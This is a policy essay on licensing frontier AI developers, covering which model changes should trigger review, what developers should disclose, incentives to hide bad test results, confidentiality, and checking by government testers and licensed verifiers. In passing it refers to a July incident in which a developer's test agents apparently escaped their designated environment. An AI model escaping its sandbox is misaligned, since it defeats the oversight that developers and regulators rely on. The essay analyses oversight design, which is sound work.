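Suppose a developer connects its chatbot to a tool that can run programs on other computers. This new feature should count as a change that calls for a new assessment, because it could let the chatbot carry out hacking instead of only advising on it. But the developer is the first to judge whether a new assessment is needed, using the process in its own framework. If a customer connects the same tool, the developer has probably not changed how it deploys the model. And if the developer's staff connect it during an internal test, no public report is due, because nobody outside the company has access.

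Further fine-tuning is the hardest case. If the developer trains its model for another month on chemistry papers and offers it to customers in the same way as before, the model has changed but its deployment has not. A strict reading of the definition excludes this case. Elsewhere, though, the bill counts the compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that fine-tuning is a substantial modification. The developer would also owe a report if the result was a "new" model, but the bill's list of definitions does not include that word, and a company could avoid the question by presenting the result as an update, such as version 5.1.

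The release of weights is the clearest of the three stages because the definition names it. But the developer may publish its report at the same time as the weights. Although that is enough for disclosure, it wouldn't work for a license, because officials would start reading the report after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write more detailed criteria. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress usually writes a basic definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. The agency can clarify the statute but can't override it. If Congress defines a modification as a change in deployment, an agency may be unable to extend that definition to cover a month of extra training. A licensing statute should therefore cover any change that could add a dangerous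 ability, whether the developer alters the weights, the tools or how people get access. It should leave the agency to list the minor changes that need no review.

### Licensing the model or the company

A license for each model suits the later stages, when there is a finished model to test, and a license for the company suits the earlier ones. A company license would have covered OpenAI's evaluations in July. But withdrawing that license would shut down every product the company sells, so a regulator might hesitate to do so over one bad model.

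The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it starts training a frontier model, and for as long as it develops, deploys or operates one. The penalty for violations would be $10,000 a day. This is a registration requirement, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to pass a safety test. Congress could turn it into a company license by adding standards and the power to refuse developers.

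ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, proposes three kinds of license in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would require a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk and shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centers able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license.

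The plan has the advantage of starting early and involving chip owners, who can notice a large training run that a developer has not declared. But the compute threshold is very low. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 250 chips would reach it, and a data center of that size would need more than three years to complete a single run of 10²⁵ operations. The rule would cover a developer that spread its training over many small sites, but also universities and ordinary businesses that could not train a frontier model on their own.

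The number of applications would be a bigger problem for the application license. In ControlAI's US version, applicants would declare the purpose and sector of each application, so that a company could not get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for any use. If 10,000 developers applied in a year and each application took two days to read, the regulator would need about 90 people reading them full time. Automatic approval for applications that closely resemble existing ones would reduce the load, if officials could trust applicants to describe their products honestly. The plan also has no separate license for publishing model weights, and once a developer has published them, anyone can build an application without telling the regulator.

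ControlAI would also ban some abilities, even in models below the thresholds. The ban on systems that escape their designated environments would give a regulator grounds to punish a breach like the one in July. Other bans are too broad to enforce as written. A rule that AI systems should not improve other AI systems could cover a coding assistant that helps an engineer fix a bug in training software. The US version words one rule backward, apparently by mistake, so that it permits a system only if nobody can make a robust safety case for it.

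Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on October 1, 2026 but has not yet introduced as a bill, would require permission first at the company level. Congress itself would grant charters to companies worth $1 billion or more, and the charters would need renewal every ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports. High-risk systems would need a second approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, endorsed the framework and compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which already have to meet public terms before they do business.

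Combining a charter with separate approval for risky systems is sound. Isolated government facilities would also have been a better place to test OpenAI's agents, although a developer would presumably run many tests itself before sending a model there.

Approval by Congress is the weakest part. The Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks by applying published standards, so the comparison with banking counts against giving the decision to legislators. American states once chartered banks one at a time by legislative vote. Applicants courted politicians, and states gradually replaced the practice with general laws that any qualified bank could use. An AI company with friends in Congress would have the same advantage, while other companies might wait for years without being given reasons they could appeal.

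The charter also covers much besides safety. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and would have to stay out of search and social media. They would also have to recognize unions and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Supporters can argue that a company's structure affects how carefully it behaves. But a regulator that must weigh these terms together could refuse a safe developer because of what it owns, or face pressure to approve an unsafe one that had met every other term.

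A ten-year charter term is very long for this industry. A company chartered at the end of 2016 would be coming up for its first renewal now, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. The framework partly makes up for this by requiring executives to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. That would discourage lying, but a false statement is perjury only if the signer does not believe it. An executive who sincerely thought that the company's test agents were isolated could have signed a certification at the start of July without committing perjury.

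## Deciding what developers must disclose

A regulator that can delay a model's release must also specify what the developer has to disclose during the delay. It can't ask for everything, because the few officials able to understand the material wouldn't have time to read it all. A sensible rule is to ask only for information that could change the regulator's decision. For example, the public may want to know how much electricity a model uses, but this wouldn't help the regulator decide whether the model is safe to release.

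By that rule, an application should contain eight kinds of information.

| Information | What the developer files | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training facts | Training compute, methods, kinds of data, any earlier model it builds on | Whether the model needs a license, and whether it is new or an update |
| Capability results | Scores for each dangerous ability, with the test conditions | Whether the model exceeds a capability threshold |
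| Safeguards | Each safeguard and how often it fails | Whether to allow release, and which safeguards must stay on |
| Security of weights | Which thieves the defenses should stop, and results of practice break-ins | Whether the developer may train or store the model |
| Internal use | What staff use the model for and which systems it can reach | Whether to limit use inside the company |
| Incidents | Failures and near misses, with causes and repairs | Whether to reopen an earlier approval |
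| Release plan | Hosted service or published weights, who gets access and when | How wide the first release may be |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the developer did not test, and what result would change its conclusion | How long permission should last, and when to repeat tests |

Capability results mean little without the test conditions. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a test network. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still do this about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the result does not show that the model is harmless. A criminal can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The application should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had, how much computing power it could use, and whether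 the testers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Failure rates for individual safeguards can also mislead. Suppose a developer uses two filters, each of which misses 2% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 dangerous requests in 10,000 get past both, but if the same trick works on both, as many as 200 do. The regulator therefore needs the failure rate of the whole system, measured against people who are trying hard to beat it.

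A developer's security disclosure should state what kind of attacker it is prepared for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, defines five levels of protection, ranging from defenses against amateurs to those against the most capable state intelligence services. A developer could say which level it has reached and supply the results of practice break-ins as evidence.

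### What the law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws share one core template. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. Developers that follow the Code send a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

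The table compares these rules with the list above. Many of the US duties apply only to large developers, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Information | State laws | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Main gap for a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training facts | Public, by release: date, languages, intended uses | AI Office, by release: also design and training methods | Public, by release: much the same as the states | US rules omit compute and training methods |
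| Capability results | Public summary, by release | AI Office, by release, with sample outputs | Public, by release | US rules do not ask for test conditions |
| Safeguards | Public summary, by release | AI Office, by release, with known limits | Public, by release | No rule clearly requires failure rates |
| Security of weights | Public framework, reviewed yearly | AI Office, by release | Public framework, reviewed yearly | California and Illinois need not hear of a theft that hurts nobody |
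| Internal use | California and Illinois: state emergency agency, normally every 3 months | No separate regular report | Commerce Department, normally every 3 months | The report can come after the use |
| Incidents | California: emergency agency, 15 days. New York and Illinois: state authorities, 72 hours | AI Office, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Commerce Department, 72 hours | State laws omit most near misses |
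| Release plan | Public, by release: uses and restrictions | AI Office, by release | Public, by release: uses and restrictions | It can arrive on the day of release |
| Remaining uncertainty | No specific duty | AI Office, by release | No specific duty | US rules omit it |

The EU Model Report comes closest to a license application. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which is most of what a safety case needs. The developer must also include a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from its tests, which makes it harder to show only favorable ones. A licensing regulator would need the full report weeks before release, but the Code requires it only by the time the model goes on the market, and allows up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and files a shorter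 interim report.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its own framework. A one-paragraph summary might be enough, but a regulator would learn almost nothing about a test from a statement like "We tested for help with biological weapons and found no significant risk." *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats how much detail California should demand as one of the main open questions.

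The most surprising gap is in the reporting of stolen weights. Under the California law, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under that clause to tell the state. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sent between chambers contains the same condition. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act omits it, so any theft of weights would count. A licensing law should omit it too, because the regulator needs to know about a theft before anyone uses the copy.

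The duty to report on internal use is also limited. California requires developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The FRONTIER Act would allow a different schedule only if the Under Secretary of Commerce agreed to it. Under either law, a developer could connect a model to its internal systems in January and first report it in March. A regulator that wanted to control risky internal uses would need notice before each one began.

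After an incident, the regulator needs to know what went wrong and whether the repair will last. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. California requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Someone investigating a breach like the one at Hugging Face would also want the agents' messages, the commands they ran and the exact version of the model. If the developer deletes such records after 30 days, they could be gone before an official asks for them. A license could require the developer to keep these records from the first day of testing.

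New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office to oversee developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that large developers will have to keep their ownership filings with the state current, and that New York can write further rules. With these powers, New York could ask for more detail without a new statute. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

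CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense of these laws as a way to learn about the risks. But a licensing regulator has to decide on a particular model, so it needs the results for that model, not just a framework describing how the company intends to make decisions.

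### How much developers disclose now

Studies from 2025 suggest that developers' published documents would rarely support a license decision. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting each other's practices. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the abilities that would make them pause development. A regulator would have to supply both before it could judge an application.

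These scores measure the content of the frameworks. A company could test its models carefully despite having a vague framework, or could ignore an excellent one. The criteria also reflect the researchers' view of good risk management, and other experts might weigh them differently.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of information. The researchers gave each company a point for each of 100 items on which it disclosed enough, such as how it obtained its training data and how it monitors its models after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. The researchers changed some items and added new companies, so the lower average does not prove that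 the same companies became more secretive. Many of the items have little to do with catastrophic risk, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave seven companies letter grades based on 33 indicators and the judgment of an expert panel. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and letter grades are partly a matter of opinion, but it is easy to check whether a company has published such tests.

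Developers have also published safety disclosures after release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Customers could still read the card and decide whether to keep using the model, but a licensing regulator would have had no card to review before release.

All of this happened before California's disclosure requirements took effect in January 2026, so developers may disclose more now. The law gives them a reason to publish on time, but it requires only summaries, which may not include the detail a regulator needs to decide on a license.

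### Why a developer might say less

Licensing could make disclosure worse, because a developer that reports a danger may have to accept new restrictions.

Economists call a version of this problem the *ratchet effect*. In the Soviet Union, a factory that beat its production target often received a higher target the next year. Managers learned to produce less than they could, to hide the factory's real capacity from planners. Weitzman (1980) modeled the effect mathematically in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

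The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer shows that its filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests when the regulator requires 99%. If the regulator then demands 99.9% from that developer forever, the developer will wish it had reported 99.1% and might stop improving the filter.

Reports of danger create a more direct problem. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous ability. Finding it early would save the developer $60 million in later repairs and lawsuits. Without a license, the test has an expected benefit of $6 million and is worth running. Now suppose that finding the ability also triggers a review that costs the developer $100 million. The expected result of running the test is then

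10% × ($60 million − $100 million) − $2 million = −$6 million.

The developer is now better off not testing, even though the test is just as useful to the public as before.

This effect is weaker if the new requirement applies to every developer. A company that has built a good filter may be glad to report the danger that makes it necessary, because its rivals will have to spend money catching up. The ratchet is strongest when the regulator negotiates duties with one company at a time, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. A regulator can also announce that it will not change its standards for a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless it finds a serious new danger. Developers could then report better results without immediately facing stricter standards.

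### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known argument, developers will disclose even if no rule requires it. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed in separate papers that buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news. Imagine 100 models with danger scores from 1 to 100, where each developer knows its own model's score and can prove it. If every developer stays silent, customers assume an average score of about 50. Developers with scores below 50 gain by publishing them. Customers now know that the silent models score between 50 and 100, so they assume about 75. That gives developers with scores from 50 to 74 a reason to publish, and this continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain.

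The law would hardly need to require disclosure if this always worked, but the argument holds only when publishing costs nothing, developers can prove what they say, and customers know the developers have the information. The last condition is the least likely to hold for AI, because a silent developer may never have run the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller with bad news can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell it from a seller with no news.

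Suppose that 50 of 100 models are dangerous and that developers are as likely to test a dangerous model as a safe one. Suppose also that they publish good results and hide bad ones.

| Models tested | Models with no published result | Share of those that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 60 | 70 | 71% |
| 20 | 90 | 56% |

If every developer tests, customers can be certain that a model is dangerous when its developer discloses no results. But if only 20 developers test, customers learn very little from a lack of disclosure, because they already knew that half of all models were dangerous.

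People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game that tested the theory. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first player usually revealed good numbers and often hid bad ones. The guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so the first player gained by hiding bad numbers. A professional regulator should be more skeptical than people playing for small sums, but ordinary customers might not be.

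The ratchet effect is therefore the bigger danger when developers choose their own tests and nobody knows which ones they ran. The argument from silence works better when everybody knows that developers can run a fixed list of tests. A licensing regulator can create those conditions by publishing the list and refusing to consider incomplete applications, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving out a bad result. A disclosure law cannot do this as easily, because the model goes on sale whether or not customers notice a missing result.

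### Making honest disclosure worthwhile

Mandatory tests are the most important remedy. The developer in the earlier example lost $6 million by testing, but it would lose far more if it couldn't release its model. The regulator should also make developers file their test plans before testing. Otherwise a developer could run ten versions of a test and report only the best result. Drug trials had a similar problem, and US law now requires companies to register many of them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, usually long before anyone knows the results.

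A mandatory test can still be weak. Developers know best how to bring out a model's abilities, and a team that wants a low score can give the model poor instructions or too little time. Rules on test conditions help, as do outside testers who repeat some of the work.

Penalties for false statements work best when someone is likely to discover the lie. If a false result saves a developer $100 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, only a fine above $1 billion would make lying unprofitable. Existing fines are far lower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million for each day a violation continued, which would total $365 million over a year if a court treated an uncorrected statement as a continuing violation. Losing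 permission to sell the model would be a much stronger deterrent.

The wording of the prohibition also determines which false statements it covers. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception, but its ban covers only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, and only in the public report on a model. It would not apply to a false quarterly summary of internal use, though a general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about something material.

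A licensing law needs an exception for honest mistakes. Any estimate can turn out to be wrong, so without the exception, lawyers would strip every useful estimate out of an application. But the exception also protects a developer that did not look very hard. The law could deal with this by requiring a responsible executive to confirm that the company ran every required test and reported every result, which the executive can know even if nobody can be sure that the model is safe.

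Employees are often the only people who know that a company has hidden or avoided a bad result. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. Illinois strengthened the duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

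The whistleblower protection may not reach enough people. The Illinois text defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training speed, or a contractor hired to test the model, might see a colleague delete a worrying result and have no protection for reporting it. A licensing law should protect anyone who works on the model. It should also protect reports about missing or misleading information in an application, since an employee may know that a result is missing without being able to show that the model is dangerous.

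### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Confidential filing removes some of developers' reasons for withholding information. A developer can tell the regulator how testers defeated its filter without telling criminals or competitors. California and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use from their public records laws.

Secrecy, however, keeps outsiders from finding mistakes that officials miss. If a developer publishes its test methods, a university researcher may notice that the test was too easy, or a rival may point out that its own model passed the same test and later caused harm. If a regulator with 50 experts kept every application secret, it would lose the help of thousands of people. Voters would also find it harder to tell whether the regulator was favoring one company, which was a serious problem with the secret thresholds of 2026.

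The usual compromise is to let developers redact sensitive passages, but the laws differ on who sees the full text. In California, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it does not have to send the original to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A licensing regulator would need that copy to evaluate the safeguards it is asked to approve.

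The FRONTIER Act lets developers withhold more from the public. They may redact passages to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any safeguard. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing the exact words that a filter looks for would help an attacker avoid them. But customers would learn a great deal from being told that a filter exists and that testers got past it in 3% of attempts, and this would give an attacker little help.

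The bill also lets a developer postpone its public report when it gives a model to customers under confidentiality agreements for security reasons. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those customers get access. The delay could suit a short preview for companies that repair vulnerable software. But the bill doesn't limit the number of customers or the length of the preview, so a widely used model could go for months without a public report. A time limit, such as 60 days, would prevent this.

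A licensing regulator could divide an application according to the harm that publication would do:

| Publish by release | Publish after a repair or delay | Keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities the developer tested, the main results and the test conditions | How testers got past a safeguard | Instructions for making weapons |
| Overall failure rates of safeguards | The causes of an incident | Details of the defenses around the weights |
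| The regulator's decision and reasons | Test questions that developers no longer use | Training methods that are valuable trade secrets |

The regulator should decide which parts of a disclosure stay confidential, because developers will tend to describe embarrassing facts as trade secrets. The Food and Drug Administration does roughly this. It keeps most of a pending drug application confidential and, after approving a drug, publishes its reviewers' assessments with trade secrets removed.

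Confidential information is useful only if it reaches the officials who need it. A developer that operates in three states may have to report the same incident to each of them, while a fourth state receives no report. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help officials notice that two companies had suffered the same attack. But it would also give more people access to the most sensitive reports, so it would be safer to send every state a short description and release the technical details only on request.

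Summaries for the public are harder to get right. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary send Congress and the president anonymized information about incidents every year, starting by January 2028. Illinois plans similar reports from 2029. But there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a report described, so officials would have to leave out many useful details. Yearly reports are also slow. If a new kind of attack worked against one company, the others would need to know that week. The regulator could immediately send them a confidential warning, then publish a fuller account naming the company once they had all fixed the problem.

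## Checking the disclosures

Even a complete application is only the developer's account of its own model, so someone else has to check it. The candidates are government testers, private verification organizations that the government licenses, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

| Checker | Access | Skill and clearance | Who pays | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing centers | Whatever developers agree to show | Technical staff, who can hold clearances | Taxpayers | Nothing |
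| Energy Department program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Code, training data and weights, by law | National laboratories; some classified tests | Taxpayers | Developers must take part before they release a model |
| Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems, by law | Commerce approves their qualifications; no clearance required | The developer | Nothing, but they recommend fixes and refer imminent dangers to Commerce |
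| Evaluators inside companies | Whatever the company allows | The company chooses them | No set rule | Nothing |

### Government testers

The main American tester is a small Commerce Department unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the fall of 2026. It takes part in the voluntary testing of models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

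Government testers have an advantage because they don't depend on a developer for their income and can hold security clearances. A cleared scientist can compare a model's answer about nerve agents with secret knowledge of what works, which a private tester usually can't do. The June executive order assigned the work of building classified hacking benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

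But developers choose what to show the testers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found any problems or whether OpenAI fixed them.

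CAISI's independence is also in doubt. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and even a well-funded tester would be a poor basis for licensing if the public suspected that a company's friends in the White House could change test results.

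Congress could protect the center by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its main findings. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte that would at least write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute has more money, but it also relies on developers' cooperation and can't stop a release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead require developers to hand over material on request, including their code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design, according to Biometric Update. The Energy Department would attack each model with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected from criminals. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent tests and *blind* evaluations, which hide information that could bias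 the result, such as which company made the model.

The bill bans release without compliance, but compliance only requires a developer to take part in the program and supply the materials. A model could therefore do badly in every test and still be released. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and use the test results to propose licensing rules to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

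Collecting the weights would also create another copy for spies to steal. Testers could avoid this by bringing their own questions and staff and running most tests on the developer's computers. The department would still need copies for a few tests, such as those that combine a model with classified data.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

To get a license as a verifier under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, an organization has to submit a plan to the Commerce Department covering five subjects:

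- the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge a developer's precautions
- how it will recommend fixes and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology
- any subcontractors it will use
- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can grant the license only after finding that the applicant has shown it is independent of the AI industry, and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The Under Secretary can form panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, to advise on these decisions.

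The independence requirement could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes CAISSI's newest benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale evidently can write a useful test, but it would find it very hard to show that it is independent of the industry.

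A licensed verifier would have a legal right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its work. The verifier would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft that the government had never seen. It would report at least every six months, and would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid.

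After a regular report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. Nothing in this procedure expressly requires the developer to make the fixes. It could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but responding on time with an inadequate plan would not clearly break any rule. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, though the phrase could refer to verifiers instead of developers.

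Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A licensing regulator could do this by refusing to approve a release until the verifier's opinion was favorable. It would need a different timetable, however, because the reports are due on a fixed schedule and a developer could release a new model five months before the next report.

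The bill lists six grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change compromises its independence from the industry
- models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it breaks its other duties under the act

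The fourth ground is the most important because it makes a verifier's license depend on results. A verifier can lose its license even without a disaster if later tests show that the benefits of a model it verified never outweighed the catastrophic risk. It can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the model failed because the developer didn't make them.

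This defense is fair, but it gives verifiers a reason to make too many recommendations. A verifier that lists 200 possible weaknesses is probably protected whichever one causes trouble, but the developer will struggle to see which five are urgent. The Under Secretary could require verifiers to rank their recommendations, and could accept a warning as a defense only if the verifier had treated it as serious at the time.

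Revocation may also be hard to use. If there were only three verifiers and one of them served half the industry, closing it down would leave several developers with nobody to check them. The Government Accountability Office would have to report each year on the number of verifiers and whether they could meet demand, which would at least warn Congress about the problem.

Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organizations would accept a $10 million fee, since one mistake could expose them to a $50 billion claim. But it also means a careless verifier would have almost nothing to lose except its license.

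### Who pays the checker

The developer would retain its own verifier and presumably pay it. For the separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework, the bill forbids making the fee depend on the result. It sets no such rule for verifiers and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. (Illinois' audit requirement faces a similar problem.)

Even a fixed fee can influence a verifier's report, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would create a 50% chance of losing the client. A harsh report would then cost it $5 million on average. A lenient report would cost it $1 million on average if there were a 2% chance that the government would notice and revoke a license worth $50 million. If an honest report would be harsh, the chance of getting caught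 being lenient would have to exceed 10% before honesty cost the verifier less.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

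Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so repeat tests would catch fewer dishonest verifiers than dishonest pollution auditors. But the FRONTIER Act already contains part of the remedy, since it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. Congress could add the rest by collecting fees from developers and having the government assign the verifiers.

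### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do some of its checking. It authorizes certain employees of a manufacturer to approve many details of a new design on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The FAA does this because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft.

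Boeing's 737 MAX shows how checks on disclosures can fail. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that Boeing classed as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency.

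Boeing had also made the software much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who knew the original version did not learn of the change. An AI regulator could easily end up relying on outdated information in the same way if a developer connected a model to new tools after the regulator had approved its test results.

The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became extremely safe, so the two crashes don't prove that delegation is always dangerous. The checkers were also Boeing's own employees, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for separate organizations and report directly to the government. The case is a stronger warning that as a regulator delegates more, it loses the experts who could tell when a delegate has missed something. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for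 the agency.

Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who could act for it and by restricting when it could delegate the review of critical features. An AI regulator could similarly let verifiers check paperwork, routine tests and internal controls, and have its own staff test the few abilities that could lead to many deaths. It should also speak directly to the engineers who ran the tests, since that would have been the quickest way for the FAA to learn about those ten seconds.

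### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator can see things that never reach a formal report, such as a test the company canceled after a worrying first result, and can watch how staff use a model before release. Someone with this access at OpenAI in July might have asked what would happen if the agents escaped from their test environment.

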